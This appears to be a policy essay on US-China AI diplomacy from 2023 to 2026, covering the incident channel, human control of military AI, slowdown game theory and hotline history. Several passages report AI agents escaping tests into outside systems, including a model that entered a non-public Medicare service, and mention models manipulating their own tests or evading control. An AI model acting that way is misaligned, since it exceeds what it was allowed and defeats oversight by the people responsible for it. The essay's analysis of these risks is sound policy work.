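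Cold War agreements on accidents did widen, though mostly to other military matters. Drug control is a more recent comparison. At a meeting in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start a working group on narcotics and to hold government talks on AI. By September 2026, police in the two countries had jointly solved several drug cases and arrested dozens of suspects, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The AI talks took place once and then lapsed for more than two years.

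Unlike the AI officials, the drug officers had cases to work on between meetings. Beijing also had another reason to help with drugs after the Trump administration imposed tariffs over fentanyl in 2025. Even so, the contrast suggests that a first meeting leads to more cooperation when it gives officials work to do afterward.

Readers can test both arguments against the official record. If the charge is right, the two governments should have discussed mainly military accidents and sent mainly military representatives. If the reply is right, later agreements should cover more issues than earlier ones, and early contacts should have helped produce them.

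### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park, the United States and China signed a declaration warning of deliberate misuse of frontier AI and of unintended problems in controlling it. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. The White House said they had affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. China listed an AI dialogue among the results but did not specify which risks it would cover. Neither government limited the subject to weapons. They separately agreed to restore military contacts that China had cut in August 2022.

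The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology and security officials led the American delegation and diplomats led the Chinese one, but both sides also brought officials from civilian agencies. The Chinese delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, and the American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department.

The governments published separate accounts. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), and had stressed that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy. China's Foreign Ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. Neither account was mainly about accidental war. The American one fits the misuse framing, except that Washington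 named the Chinese government as one of those misusing AI. The Chinese one was largely about access to technology.

The mismatch probably made a specific result less likely. A diplomat who manages the whole relationship can treat chip controls as part of the problem, but an American official sent to discuss AI risk has no authority to negotiate them. The two sides announced no joint commitment and no date for another round.

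The first exact commitment came six months later, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment closely fits the accident framing, and the American and Chinese versions of the sentence are almost identical, which is unusual in this record.

The Lima sentence is also very narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2024, at a conference in Seoul on military AI, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a wider formula that would keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out that decision. The wider formula could cover the warning software whose output a president sees. The Lima sentence required no new commitment from Washington, because the United States had already promised the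 wider version in a 2022 review of its nuclear policy.

In Lima, the presidents also said that AI safety should improve and that countries should develop military AI prudently, and they noted that each country had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. A government could agree with all of this without changing what it does. The two governments had discussed AI broadly for a year, and the only specific statement they produced was about nuclear weapons.

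### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the AI dialogue did not resume that year. When he visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the US government said its concern was misuse by non-state groups, while the Chinese government confirmed only that there would be a dialogue.

Both governments place AI under the broader heading of "strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that the presidents wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms control specialists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. But Trump and Xi were describing the whole relationship, including trade, so the phrase is weak evidence that either of them had nuclear accidents in mind.

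Experts disagreed about how much the summit had achieved for AI. Fudan University (2026) credited it with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expressed less confidence in the new channels. At that point the governments had agreed to talk but had not publicly settled on the topics.

The agenda was still broad in July. Reports collected by Asia Times put frontier model risks and intellectual property protection at the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington. Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that they would be the first official AI talks under Trump. They came 28 months after Geneva, and few officials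 who had built a working relationship there were probably still able to use it.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, both economic officials, discussed AI along with tariffs when they met in New York on Sunday 20 September. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that the two teams considered a communication channel for AI concerns. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that they talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of possible threats.

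Beijing described the meeting mainly as part of its trade diplomacy. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesman said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Other topics at that round included tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. The ministry said it would follow up through the same mechanism, so trade negotiators seemed to be responsible for at least part of the AI dialogue.

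Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese account of his talks with Trump on 24 September, in which Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. He also repeated that AI must stay under human control. His remarks were about misuse and loss of control, with no special emphasis on war.

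On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", along with a channel for incidents. Apart from using the term AI, the Chinese text differed only slightly, in the timing of the next exchange. The White House promised it "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* shows.

The phrase "risks and benefits" could fit any of the four framings. An incident channel seems closer to the accident framing, and the headline of the same article compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. But the agreed sentence doesn't mention weapons or armed forces.

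The two governments left military crises to the separate memorandum, which their armed forces agreed to sign "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. If fear of accidental war had driven the whole AI agenda, they would probably have combined the AI channel with the military memorandum. Keeping them apart lets the AI channel cover civilian incidents, but it could also leave officials unsure which line to use, for example if an American official learned that a company's AI agent had entered a Chinese military network.

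The American side played down the AI results. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). This does not fit the charge's claim that leaders exaggerate their progress, at least in September.

Beijing also limited what it expected of the dialogue. On 28 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether talks with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). Because China wants the UN to handle the general rules, it has less reason to negotiate them with its main rival.

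### What the incident channel covers

On 17 November, two months after the announcement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the incident channel, which incidents the governments would have to report or what either should do after an alert. No later announcement appears to have filled these gaps.

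Bessent has described its purpose in somewhat different ways. His September proposal concerned AI incidents related to national security, but in November he spoke of serious incidents involving either country's models, which could include an accident at a company. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack common criteria for deciding when an incident warrants notice.

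Which cases the accident framing covers depends on how "accident" is defined, as an incident in Australia shows. OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company had no evidence that the model had seen records about individual patients.

Suppose the model had entered a similar service run by China's health ministry. Washington would have to call if the channel covered any intrusion into the other country's public services, but not if it covered only events involving armed forces. Both definitions fit the accident framing, because both concern events that a government might mistake for an attack.

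People who worry about loss of control would want a call whenever a model gets out of a test, wherever it goes. Under that rule, Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the Australian case itself. Supporters of the misuse framing would want to know if someone had stolen a powerful model's weights, even if nobody had used them yet. The phrase "AI incidents" could mean any of these, and whoever defines it will largely decide which danger the channel is for.

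The definition also matters to the argument that small steps lead to further cooperation. In 2026, American companies' models entered outside systems in about ten publicly known cases, and none is known to have reached a Chinese system. A channel reserved for incidents that affect the other country might have gone unused all year, and its staff would not have developed a habit of talking. If the governments reported every escape from a test, they would speak every month or so, often about something minor enough to discuss calmly.

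Companies would dislike having their mistakes reported to a foreign government, and each report might help the recipient find a weakness in the other country's systems. American officials could expect to report more often at first, since the known cases all involve American companies, and they might doubt that Chinese companies were really having fewer incidents. A tolerable compromise might be to lower the reporting threshold but require less detail in each report.

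### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the American agenda in New York on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations. His remarks fit the accident framing. He said the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report.

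He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, neither of which an accident hotline would normally cover. Testing before release is civilian work, done mostly by companies, and sharing test methods is close to the shared-science framing. The point about human judgment could concern weapons or loss of control.

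Bessent's speech is the best evidence against the charge that accident framing confines cooperation to rare military cases. In one passage, he moved from preventing misunderstandings to testing commercial models. The two are connected because an agent that escapes from a poor test may cause a false alarm, so a government that wants fewer false alarms has a reason to ask how companies test their agents.

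The accident framing can bring part of civilian AI development into the talks, but not all of it. Someone who cares only about false alarms would want companies to keep their agents off foreign networks, but would have no reason to ask whether a model could help a terrorist design a pathogen. The same person might not object if two companies raced to build systems they barely understood, as long as the tests stayed sealed.

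Bessent was also describing what he expected, not an agreement. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing before release or human authority over important decisions as subjects. Beijing may well accept testing as a subject, since Chinese experts have supported discussing it, but an American speech is not enough to establish that it has.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the missing November session

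On 16 November, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether a separate AI declaration, which the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries, would affect the coming summit. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. On 20 November Bessent told the television network CNBC what they had agreed about military AI, and counted it among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne carries Reuters' account of the interview. He put the agreement in three ways, which differ more than they seem to at first:

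- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Suppose an admiral orders an operation with 200 drones, and the drones' software then chooses each target. The operation would comply with the third version because a human launched it. The first version would also require a human to be involved in choosing each target. Compliance with the second would depend on whether an individual strike counts as a major action. Requiring a human to be "involved" is also a weak condition, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds meets it.

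The Chinese account was more general. According to Xinhua's French-language report, *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. He did not tie those words to military decisions. The accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's contains the military commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the commitment would work.

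Bessent's version fits the accident framing, and his pride in it is consistent with the charge that this framing confines cooperation to rare military cases. By the Treasury secretary's account, the most concrete AI result of Trump's trip was a promise about major military actions. The promise required little change from the United States, because a 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, already called for appropriate human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons.

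It is less clear whether the two governments held the dialogue they had promised for November. As of 17 November they had announced no separate date, and no public report of a session seems to have appeared by early December, though officials may have met privately. The governments could also count the presidents' own conversation as the next exchange, since the American wording allows it and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If that conversation was the only exchange, the people who test models did not meet.

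Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and its report mentions no planned agreement on AI. According to Xinhua, they also decided in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for US–China relations. The plan would be a natural place to name the offices responsible for the incident channel and the dialogue.

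### Trade officials in charge

The charge that accident framing confines cooperation to rare military cases is mostly wrong about who attends the talks. The Treasury has led the American side since the spring of 2026, and a vice premier responsible for the economy has led the Chinese side. If the charge were right, we would expect defence officials to lead the talks. The delegations at Geneva in 2024 were also civilian.

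Trade officials are used to exchanging concessions, so they may treat an AI safety measure as something to offer in return for lower tariffs or easier access to chips. A trade dispute could then delay a warning system that both countries need. Bessent and He also have no obvious expertise in testing models or in nuclear command, so they would have to bring in experts.

On the other hand, trade officials meet often. The New York talks were the eighth round of their consultations, and the governments agreed to the incident channel five days after discussing it there. The earlier Geneva talks had shown that a separate AI dialogue could easily lapse. Including AI in trade negotiations gives it regular meetings, but it must then compete with soybeans and tariffs for the ministers' time.

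The evidence for the first-step reply is also mixed. Between Lima and Shenzhen, the reported commitment grew from nuclear weapons to major military actions in general, even though Biden's successor rejected much of his AI policy. But the commitment stayed within military affairs, and given the long gap after Geneva, there is little sign that contacts between officials produced the expansion.

Cooperation could also start small outside the military. Kyle Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests beginning with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. If small agreements do create useful habits, one between model testers might lead to wider work on civilian AI more easily than one between admirals would.

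### The framing or the leaders

The narrow commitments have at least two possible causes. Describing AI as a danger of accidental war may have led both governments to focus on weapons. Or the leaders may have wanted no more than they agreed to, however their officials described the risk.

Officials also tried other framings, and the results offer some evidence on this question. Bessent began in May with misuse and a protocol to keep models from non-state groups, but the September agreement contained no such protocol. Xi spoke of human control in both Washington and Shenzhen, but neither meeting produced a published limit on how companies build or test models. If the accident framing were the main obstacle, talks that began with a different danger should have got further on civilian AI.

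Trump's views are a simpler explanation. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) says he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. A president who thinks this has little reason to accept limits on American companies, whether diplomats present them as preventing accidents or a loss of control. He can agree to a channel and to human control of major operations because neither slows companies down.

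Beijing has its own reasons to keep cooperation narrow. It wants the UN to handle general rules, it suspects Washington of using safety to hold China back, and its companies benefit from publishing powerful models. Xi's stronger language about control does not show that he would accept a binding limit. There is no public record of Washington turning down a Chinese proposal for one.

Military promises are also quicker to make than promises about companies, under any framing. A president can order his generals to keep a person in charge of a weapon, and can promise a rival that he has done so. To promise that every company will test its models in a certain way, he needs a law, a regulator or an agreement with the companies. This difference is only part of the answer, because Washington was able to stop the sale of two American models in 2026, and Beijing has more control over its companies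 than Washington does.

The framing probably still matters in a smaller way. Leaders who want to do little can use it to present a military promise as progress on AI risk in general, which is close to what Bessent did after Shenzhen. Voters and journalists who think of AI danger as a machine launching missiles may be satisfied with that. Those who had heard from the start that commercial models were part of the problem would be more likely to ask what had happened to the testing exchange Bessent had promised ten days earlier.

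Officials who want wider cooperation could use the same language to get it. The two governments have agreed on the word "incidents" without restricting it to weapons, and Bessent has publicly connected misunderstandings with the testing of commercial models. An American negotiator could ask for a joint review of how the 2026 escapes happened and call it accident prevention. Trump has already approved the channel, so the review could begin without his accepting a new guardrail.

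## What each framing asks of a rival, and whether the rival will comply

A joint review of how AI agents escaped from tests in 2026 would have few drawbacks for either government beyond some embarrassment. Other requests would require greater sacrifices, and a government that agrees to one may later find it convenient to break its word.

The accident framing mainly requires the two governments to communicate. Officials have to warn the other side when something has gone wrong, often before they understand what happened, and answer when the other side calls. Each government can tell whether the other answers, but not whether it is sharing everything it knows.

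Preventing misuse takes policing and better security at AI companies. Both governments want much of this anyway, since neither wants criminals or spies to steal its best models. Screening customers is a bigger request, because companies lose business and much of the benefit goes to foreigners. A rival can check some of these measures from outside by opening accounts and testing which requests a model will answer, but it can't see how well a company guards its weights.

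Supporters of shared science want openness. Outsiders can count the papers a laboratory publishes but cannot see the results it withholds, so a government could honour the agreement while releasing only what it didn't mind sharing.

People who worry about loss of control ask for measures ranging from structured talks to slower development. Slower development is the hardest of these to ask of a rival, because a country that slowed down could lose its lead, and one that secretly kept going would gain from the other's restraint.

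### A hotline and a slowdown in numbers

A rough calculation shows how different a hotline and a slowdown are. The numbers are all invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

The first case is a channel for reporting incidents. Each government that joins gives up 1, for the staff and the embarrassment, and gains 3 only if the other joins too. If both join, each comes out 2 ahead. A government that joins alone loses 1, and one that stays out gets 0.

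Each government should join if it thinks the chance that the other will join is above one third, because joining is worth 3p − 1 on average, where p is that chance. A government also gains nothing by signing up and then not taking part, since it would get at most 0 instead of 2.

Now suppose the two governments consider slowing AI development. A country that slows loses 5 (k) because products and medicines are delayed. If only one country slows, it also loses 20 (a) to the other. Each country that slows makes a catastrophe less likely, which lowers the expected loss for both countries by D.

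A country that slows gains *D* and loses *k*, whatever its rival does. If the rival is racing, the country also loses *a*. If the rival is slowing too, the country gives up the chance to gain *a*. So slowing leaves the country better off only if *D* is greater than *k* + *a*, which is 25.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if D = 10 | Payoffs if D = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 15 each | 55 each |
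| Only one slows | −15 for the slower, 30 for the racer | 5 for the slower, 50 for the racer |
| Both race | 0 each | 0 each |

With D at 10, both countries race, although both would be better off if neither did, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. With D at 30, each slows whatever the other does. The costs and the rivalry are the same in both columns, so the outcome depends on beliefs about the danger. A government that thought D was either 10 or 30 would slow only if it were more than 75 percent confident in the higher figure.

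The argument over slowing down in September 2026 was partly about the size of D. Amodei (2026) described a large D in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. President Trump was describing a large value of a when he played down the idea of a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

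Two days after the essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only disrupt the governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Amodei had made this reaction likely by asking Washington, in the same essay, to keep restricting China's access to chips. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, don't treat the refusal as permanent. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

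In the table, a country's best choice is the same whatever its rival does, but Bessent's reason for rejecting a pause, that "the Chinese won't pause", implies that the American answer might change if China paused. The best choice can depend on the rival if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose a country that falls behind loses 20, one that gets ahead gains only 5, and D is 12. If the rival slows, slowing is worth 19 and racing is worth 17. If the rival races, slowing is worth −13 and racing is worth 0. Each country would then slow if it could be sure that the other was slowing.

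Wagman (2026) seems to have this case in mind when she writes, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Whether she is right depends on how much leaders value a lead, and Trump's remark suggests that he values one highly.

### Why a slowdown needs verification

In the earlier case where D is 10, the two countries could each get 15 by agreeing to slow, but each could then get 30 by secretly racing. If a country resumes racing as soon as it catches the other cheating, a cheat caught in time gets 0. If the chance of catching the cheat in time is v, cheating then yields 30 × (1 − v) on average, which is less than the 15 from keeping the agreement when v is above one half.

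Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, considers perfect verification impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that compliance makes strategic sense. She would also have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that trigger a slowdown, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models manipulating their own tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. She thinks waiting until a model can already copy itself and evade control would risk acting too late.

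Verification matters most to governments that find the danger serious but not overwhelming. With these costs, an agreement benefits both countries whenever D is above 2.5, but each country would slow down without one only when D is above 25. Between those values, each needs to know what the other is doing. Emily Otto, one of nine contributors to a collection by Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) in *AI Safety*, takes roughly the position of a country for which D is above 25. She wants the United States to lead by example and forbid its laboratories from fully automating their research.

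A hotline needs no inspectors because neither side gains from a breach, and each would notice one as soon as a call went unanswered. The messages are harder to trust, since an attacker could also claim an accident. But the other side can check a specific message without inspecting anyone's laboratories. If American engineers say that cutting three connections will stop an agent, Chinese engineers can cut them and see whether it stops.

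### How far verification has come

Companies have still not agreed on what pacing means, so inspectors would not yet know what to inspect. The possibilities Leicht lists include limits on how companies could use their computing power, or on how they could divide their resources between selling today's models and building new ones. Singer calls the science of verification nascent and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

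Computing power is probably the easiest thing to monitor, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of expensive chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check the snapshots against the developer's record of the training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They thought governments could verify compliance this way after much more research.

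Monitoring chips would miss some important advances. A company that found a better training method could make a much stronger model without using more computing power, and an inspector counting chips would see nothing unusual.

People inside a company can see more. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so they can check its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November the evaluators had begun work, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

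Placing evaluators inside companies is the most practical progress so far, but it does little to reassure a rival government. As Wagman notes, it solves the verification problem within the laboratory, not between strategic rivals. Chinese officials have no particular reason to believe an American evaluator who reports that Anthropic is keeping its word, or to assume that no other American company is racing in secret. New START let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered anything like that for AI.

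### Crisis calls since 1998

A hotline should be much easier, and that claim can be checked against history. The United States and China have had a secure line between their presidents since 1998, a defence link since 2008 and a line for cybercrime since 2016. The table lists occasions when Washington tried to talk during high tension. Most come from *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), and the 2009 case comes from Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

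| Year | Event | What happened when Washington tried to talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, accidentally by Washington's account | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | Chinese and American aircraft collide near Hainan | The Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | The phone rang unanswered, and officials talked about 24 hours later |
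| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | Beijing fears that Trump will provoke a crisis before the election | The top American general reassured his counterpart over the defence link |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and the top general could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The Chinese defence minister declined the call |

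The 2001 collision is the closest of these to the accidents that supporters of hotlines have in mind. President Bush apparently tried 12 times to reach Jiang, according to a former member of his national security team quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent wars, describes in a May 2022 report how both governments took public positions before they knew the facts, which made a private compromise harder. They ended the dispute with a letter in which Washington said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for entering Chinese airspace without verbal clearance. The letter did not apologise for the collision, and neither government insisted on settling who had caused it.

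The balloon incident is a weaker test because the United States shot the balloon down on purpose. Within hours of the shootdown on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Wei refused, and China's Defence Ministry later said this was because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

The equipment was not to blame. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered American test calls and accepted good wishes on Chinese holidays. When Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff said they would check with their leaders, but nothing happened.

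Regular meetings have had a similar history. Crisis Group found that officers often spent their meetings under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement arguing over whether American operations near China belonged on the agenda. In December 2020 that argument prevented a meeting. In August 2022, after Pelosi's visit, Beijing cancelled the meetings along with two other sets of military talks, though it didn't withdraw from the agreement. The meetings resumed in April 2024.

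The two militaries still describe these meetings differently. MarineLink's *US, Chinese Military Officials Discuss Safety* (2025) quotes an American statement that the April 2025 session in Shanghai was meant to reduce "unsafe and unprofessional" actions by Chinese ships and aircraft. After a session in Hawaii in late May 2026, the Chinese military condemned American close-in reconnaissance in its statement, according to China Daily's *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026).

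### Seat belts for speeders

Beijing's refusals follow from its view that American forces with a hotline will take more risks near China, just as a driver who feels safe drives faster. Freeman and McFarland summarise this view as "seatbelts for speeders". They put the phrase in quotation marks but attribute it to nobody, so it may be an American paraphrase rather than a Chinese official's words.

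The complaint is well documented. Chinese experts told Crisis Group that the maritime rules "provide safety" for American operations near China but do much less for Chinese forces, which seldom operate near the United States. One Chinese analyst said, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." The American scholar Douglas Paal described the Chinese view similarly to China Daily in March 2023, saying the Chinese believe Washington intends its guardrails to enable American behaviour.

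The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out most of the benefit. Later research on seat-belt laws found a much smaller effect. Military rules may likewise do little to encourage recklessness. Crisis Group reports that some experts credit the rules with making encounters more professional, and no collision like the one near Hainan in 2001 has happened since.

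The complaint applies fairly well to AI. An American company that knows Washington can phone Beijing after an AI escapes may feel freer to run dangerous tests, and a Chinese official could fairly say, "Don't run them, and then it will be safe." People who want to slow AI development because they fear losing control of it would agree.

The silence also has organisational causes. RSIS (2023), a research school in Singapore, notes that China's centralised system leaves officials little freedom to deal with American counterparts. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior officer who spoke to a foreign government could face accusations of foreign influence. Officials don't want to talk until their leaders have decided on a response, which may take days.

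### Risk as a form of pressure

The accident framing assumes that both governments want the risk of accidental war to be as low as possible. The American economist Thomas Schelling showed that they might not, because this risk can make a threat believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he considered threats that a country would be mad to carry out. Few people would believe a leader who threatened to start a nuclear war over a small island. But the leader can do something that might lead to war by accident, such as sending ships to confront the other side's, and let the opponent decide whether to back away. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pictured two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. One can't frighten the other by threatening to jump, but can by moving about where either might slip.

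China appears to use risk in this way. Doshi (2020), an American specialist on China, writes that China relies on dangerous intercepts to impose risk on American surveillance flights and naval patrols near its coast. A rule that made every encounter safe would deprive Beijing of that leverage. President Nixon used the same method in October 1969, when he secretly put American nuclear forces on higher alert, partly to make Moscow worry about what he might do over Vietnam.

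A government can use risk as pressure and still want a way to stop. Schelling himself was among the Americans who argued for a direct line to Moscow. But a leader who answers the phone early in a crisis gives up some of the pressure. RSIS thinks that taking a call might look to Beijing like giving in too soon. It cites a 2020 Chinese military textbook, *Science of Military Strategy*, which suggests using unavoidable crises for political ends. Chinese military writers also write of "effective control", which Freeman and McFarland explain as shaping a crisis to China's advantage, by escalating if necessary.

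That requires confidence that the crisis will not get out of hand. For *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Cunningham and Fravel studied Chinese-language writings and interviewed Chinese strategists. The strategists doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. They therefore expected leaders on both sides to hold back, which would probably keep a conventional war conventional. American experts worried more about sliding into nuclear war by mistake, but were more confident that a small nuclear exchange could stay small. Cunningham and Fravel feared that Chinese leaders might miss the signs that a war was about to turn nuclear, and that the two sets of beliefs together could make the war escalate quickly.

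Their research predates much of China's nuclear build-up. The Pentagon estimated that China had a warhead stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 warheads by 2024, and Chinese thinking may have changed as the stockpile grew.

With the invented payoffs, joining a channel was the obvious choice because each government valued it at 3 and gave up 1 to join. But if Chinese leaders think escalation is unlikely anyway, they may value a hotline at less than 1. If they also see a crisis as a chance to put pressure on Washington, they lose more than 1 by answering. They might still sign, because Freeman and McFarland find that Beijing uses negotiations over hotlines to repair relations after a crisis. It would then make sense for China to sign an agreement and leave calls unanswered. Accident measures are easy to agree on, but the record since 1998 gives little reason to think that China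 will readily use them.

### Whether an AI channel could do better

The one success in the table is encouraging for cooperation on AI risk. Chinese leaders refused calls mostly when they were angry with Washington, but they accepted one in the autumn of 2020, when they thought an American attack might be imminent and wanted reassurance. A false alarm from an AI system, or an American agent inside a Chinese military network, could produce the same fear.

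Beijing wants surveillance flights to stop and may like them to feel dangerous, but it gains nothing from leaving an American company's escaped agent loose in a Chinese hospital's computers until the political atmosphere improves. This argument is weaker if the agent belongs to the American military, because Beijing might then prefer a public dispute to a private explanation.

A better-designed hotline could ease the fear of speaking out of turn. Freeman and McFarland describe a proposal by Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for a text-only line on which an official can confirm receipt of a message without replying to it. A duty officer could do this without waiting days for the leadership. In an AI incident, the sender might first report which organisation ran the system, whether anyone had ordered the intrusion and how to block it.

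Crisis Group describes an exercise that shows the value of agreeing on such a message beforehand. American and Chinese experts played out an incident in which the Chinese military had accidentally shot down an American aircraft. The Chinese players knew it was an accident and assumed the Americans did too, so they didn't say so in the first call. The Americans thought the Chinese were hiding something and wondered whether the attack had been deliberate. They learned that it was an accident only when they asked directly.

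In 2020, Doshi saw reasons for cautious optimism about China. Its military had less weakness to hide, its forces were meeting American ones in more parts of the world, and Xi might trust his officers to talk because he had firmer control over them. Doshi also wrote that Beijing had indicated it would stop making the whole military relationship depend on politics, but less than two years later it cancelled three sets of military talks over Pelosi's visit. China does seem willing to set up hotlines where it sees a use for them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* mentions that it agreed to one between the Vietnamese navy and the Chinese command responsible for the South China Sea.

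Some Americans think another hotline could do harm. Pacific Forum (2022) published an argument that it would give false hope of settling disputes faster in a crisis. That hope is dangerous if commanders or AI companies take more risks because they expect someone to answer. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Washington keep negotiating but stop relying on the results. They would add quiet channels that Beijing has less reason to cut off, such as low-profile official meetings and Track II dialogues. In 2020, Track II participants helped by telling the Pentagon about Chinese fears.

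### American doubts about Beijing's motives

Many Americans suspect that Beijing wants something else from the talks. James Lewis, writing with Rostoum and colleagues, thinks Xi hopes to extract concessions from Trump while giving up little, and to use them to gain an advantage over the United States. Chen Xia, the Chinese columnist who expected toothless clauses on risk, said almost the same about Washington, which he said wanted "maximum political gain at minimum cost" (quoted in Asia Times).

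One suspicion is that China is stalling until it has more computing power. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites analysts who expect China's AI industry to stop being short of computing power in 24 to 36 months. If they are right, anything that holds American companies back until then helps China, but talks alone don't hold them back. The suspicion is therefore a good reason to be careful about an unverified slowdown, but not to refuse a phone line.

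Others worry that American officials who explain how they test models, or how an agent broke into a network, may teach Beijing something useful. But the former American officials whom Chow quotes pointed out that both sides can learn from these exchanges. One of them, Jeannette Chu, who used to handle export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, even mentioned learning how to exploit Chinese vulnerabilities.

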